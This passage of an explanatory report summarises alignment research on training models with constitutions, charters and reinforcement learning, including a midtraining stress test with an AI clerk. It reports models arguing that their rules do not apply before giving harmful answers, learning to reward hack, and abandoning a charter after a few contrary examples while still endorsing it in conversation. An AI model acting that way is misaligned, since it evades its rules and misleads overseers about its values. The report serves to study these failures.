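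The rule did affect how the models justified their answers. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models trained on a constitution first argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers. A model that has learned a rule can apparently also learn to argue that the rule does not apply, and having a value behind the rule did not make this less common.

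These results don't contradict Anthropic's. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to reduce the risk that a model learns to reward hack when its training tasks encourage it. Their improvements lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded good conduct. Khursheed and colleagues deliberately rewarded bad conduct, and every coding task in their training allowed cheating, which made it a harsher test than most real training.

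Even a few contrary examples can be enough. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.

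When the two conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones in which the clerk broke the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. After this, the model followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, it could still state the rules and endorsed them about as often as before.

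Nobody had marked those 164 assignments as wrong. A developer who relies on a written account of good conduct therefore still has to find the bad examples in the fine-tuning data, or at least keep the model from following them. A small number of good examples can also weaken a bad tendency. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but only 46% after 2% of its examples had favoured the charter.

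Descriptions also worked less well than examples in another experiment, where the fine-tuning examples always followed the charter but showed only five of its seven clauses in use. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time if it had first trained on documents about the charter, and 19% if it had not. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when the documents only described those two clauses instead of showing them in use.

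A developer can also reward good conduct directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training had not covered, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Khursheed and colleagues report that these models resisted later harmful fine-tuning better than a comparison model trained with the same amount of computation.
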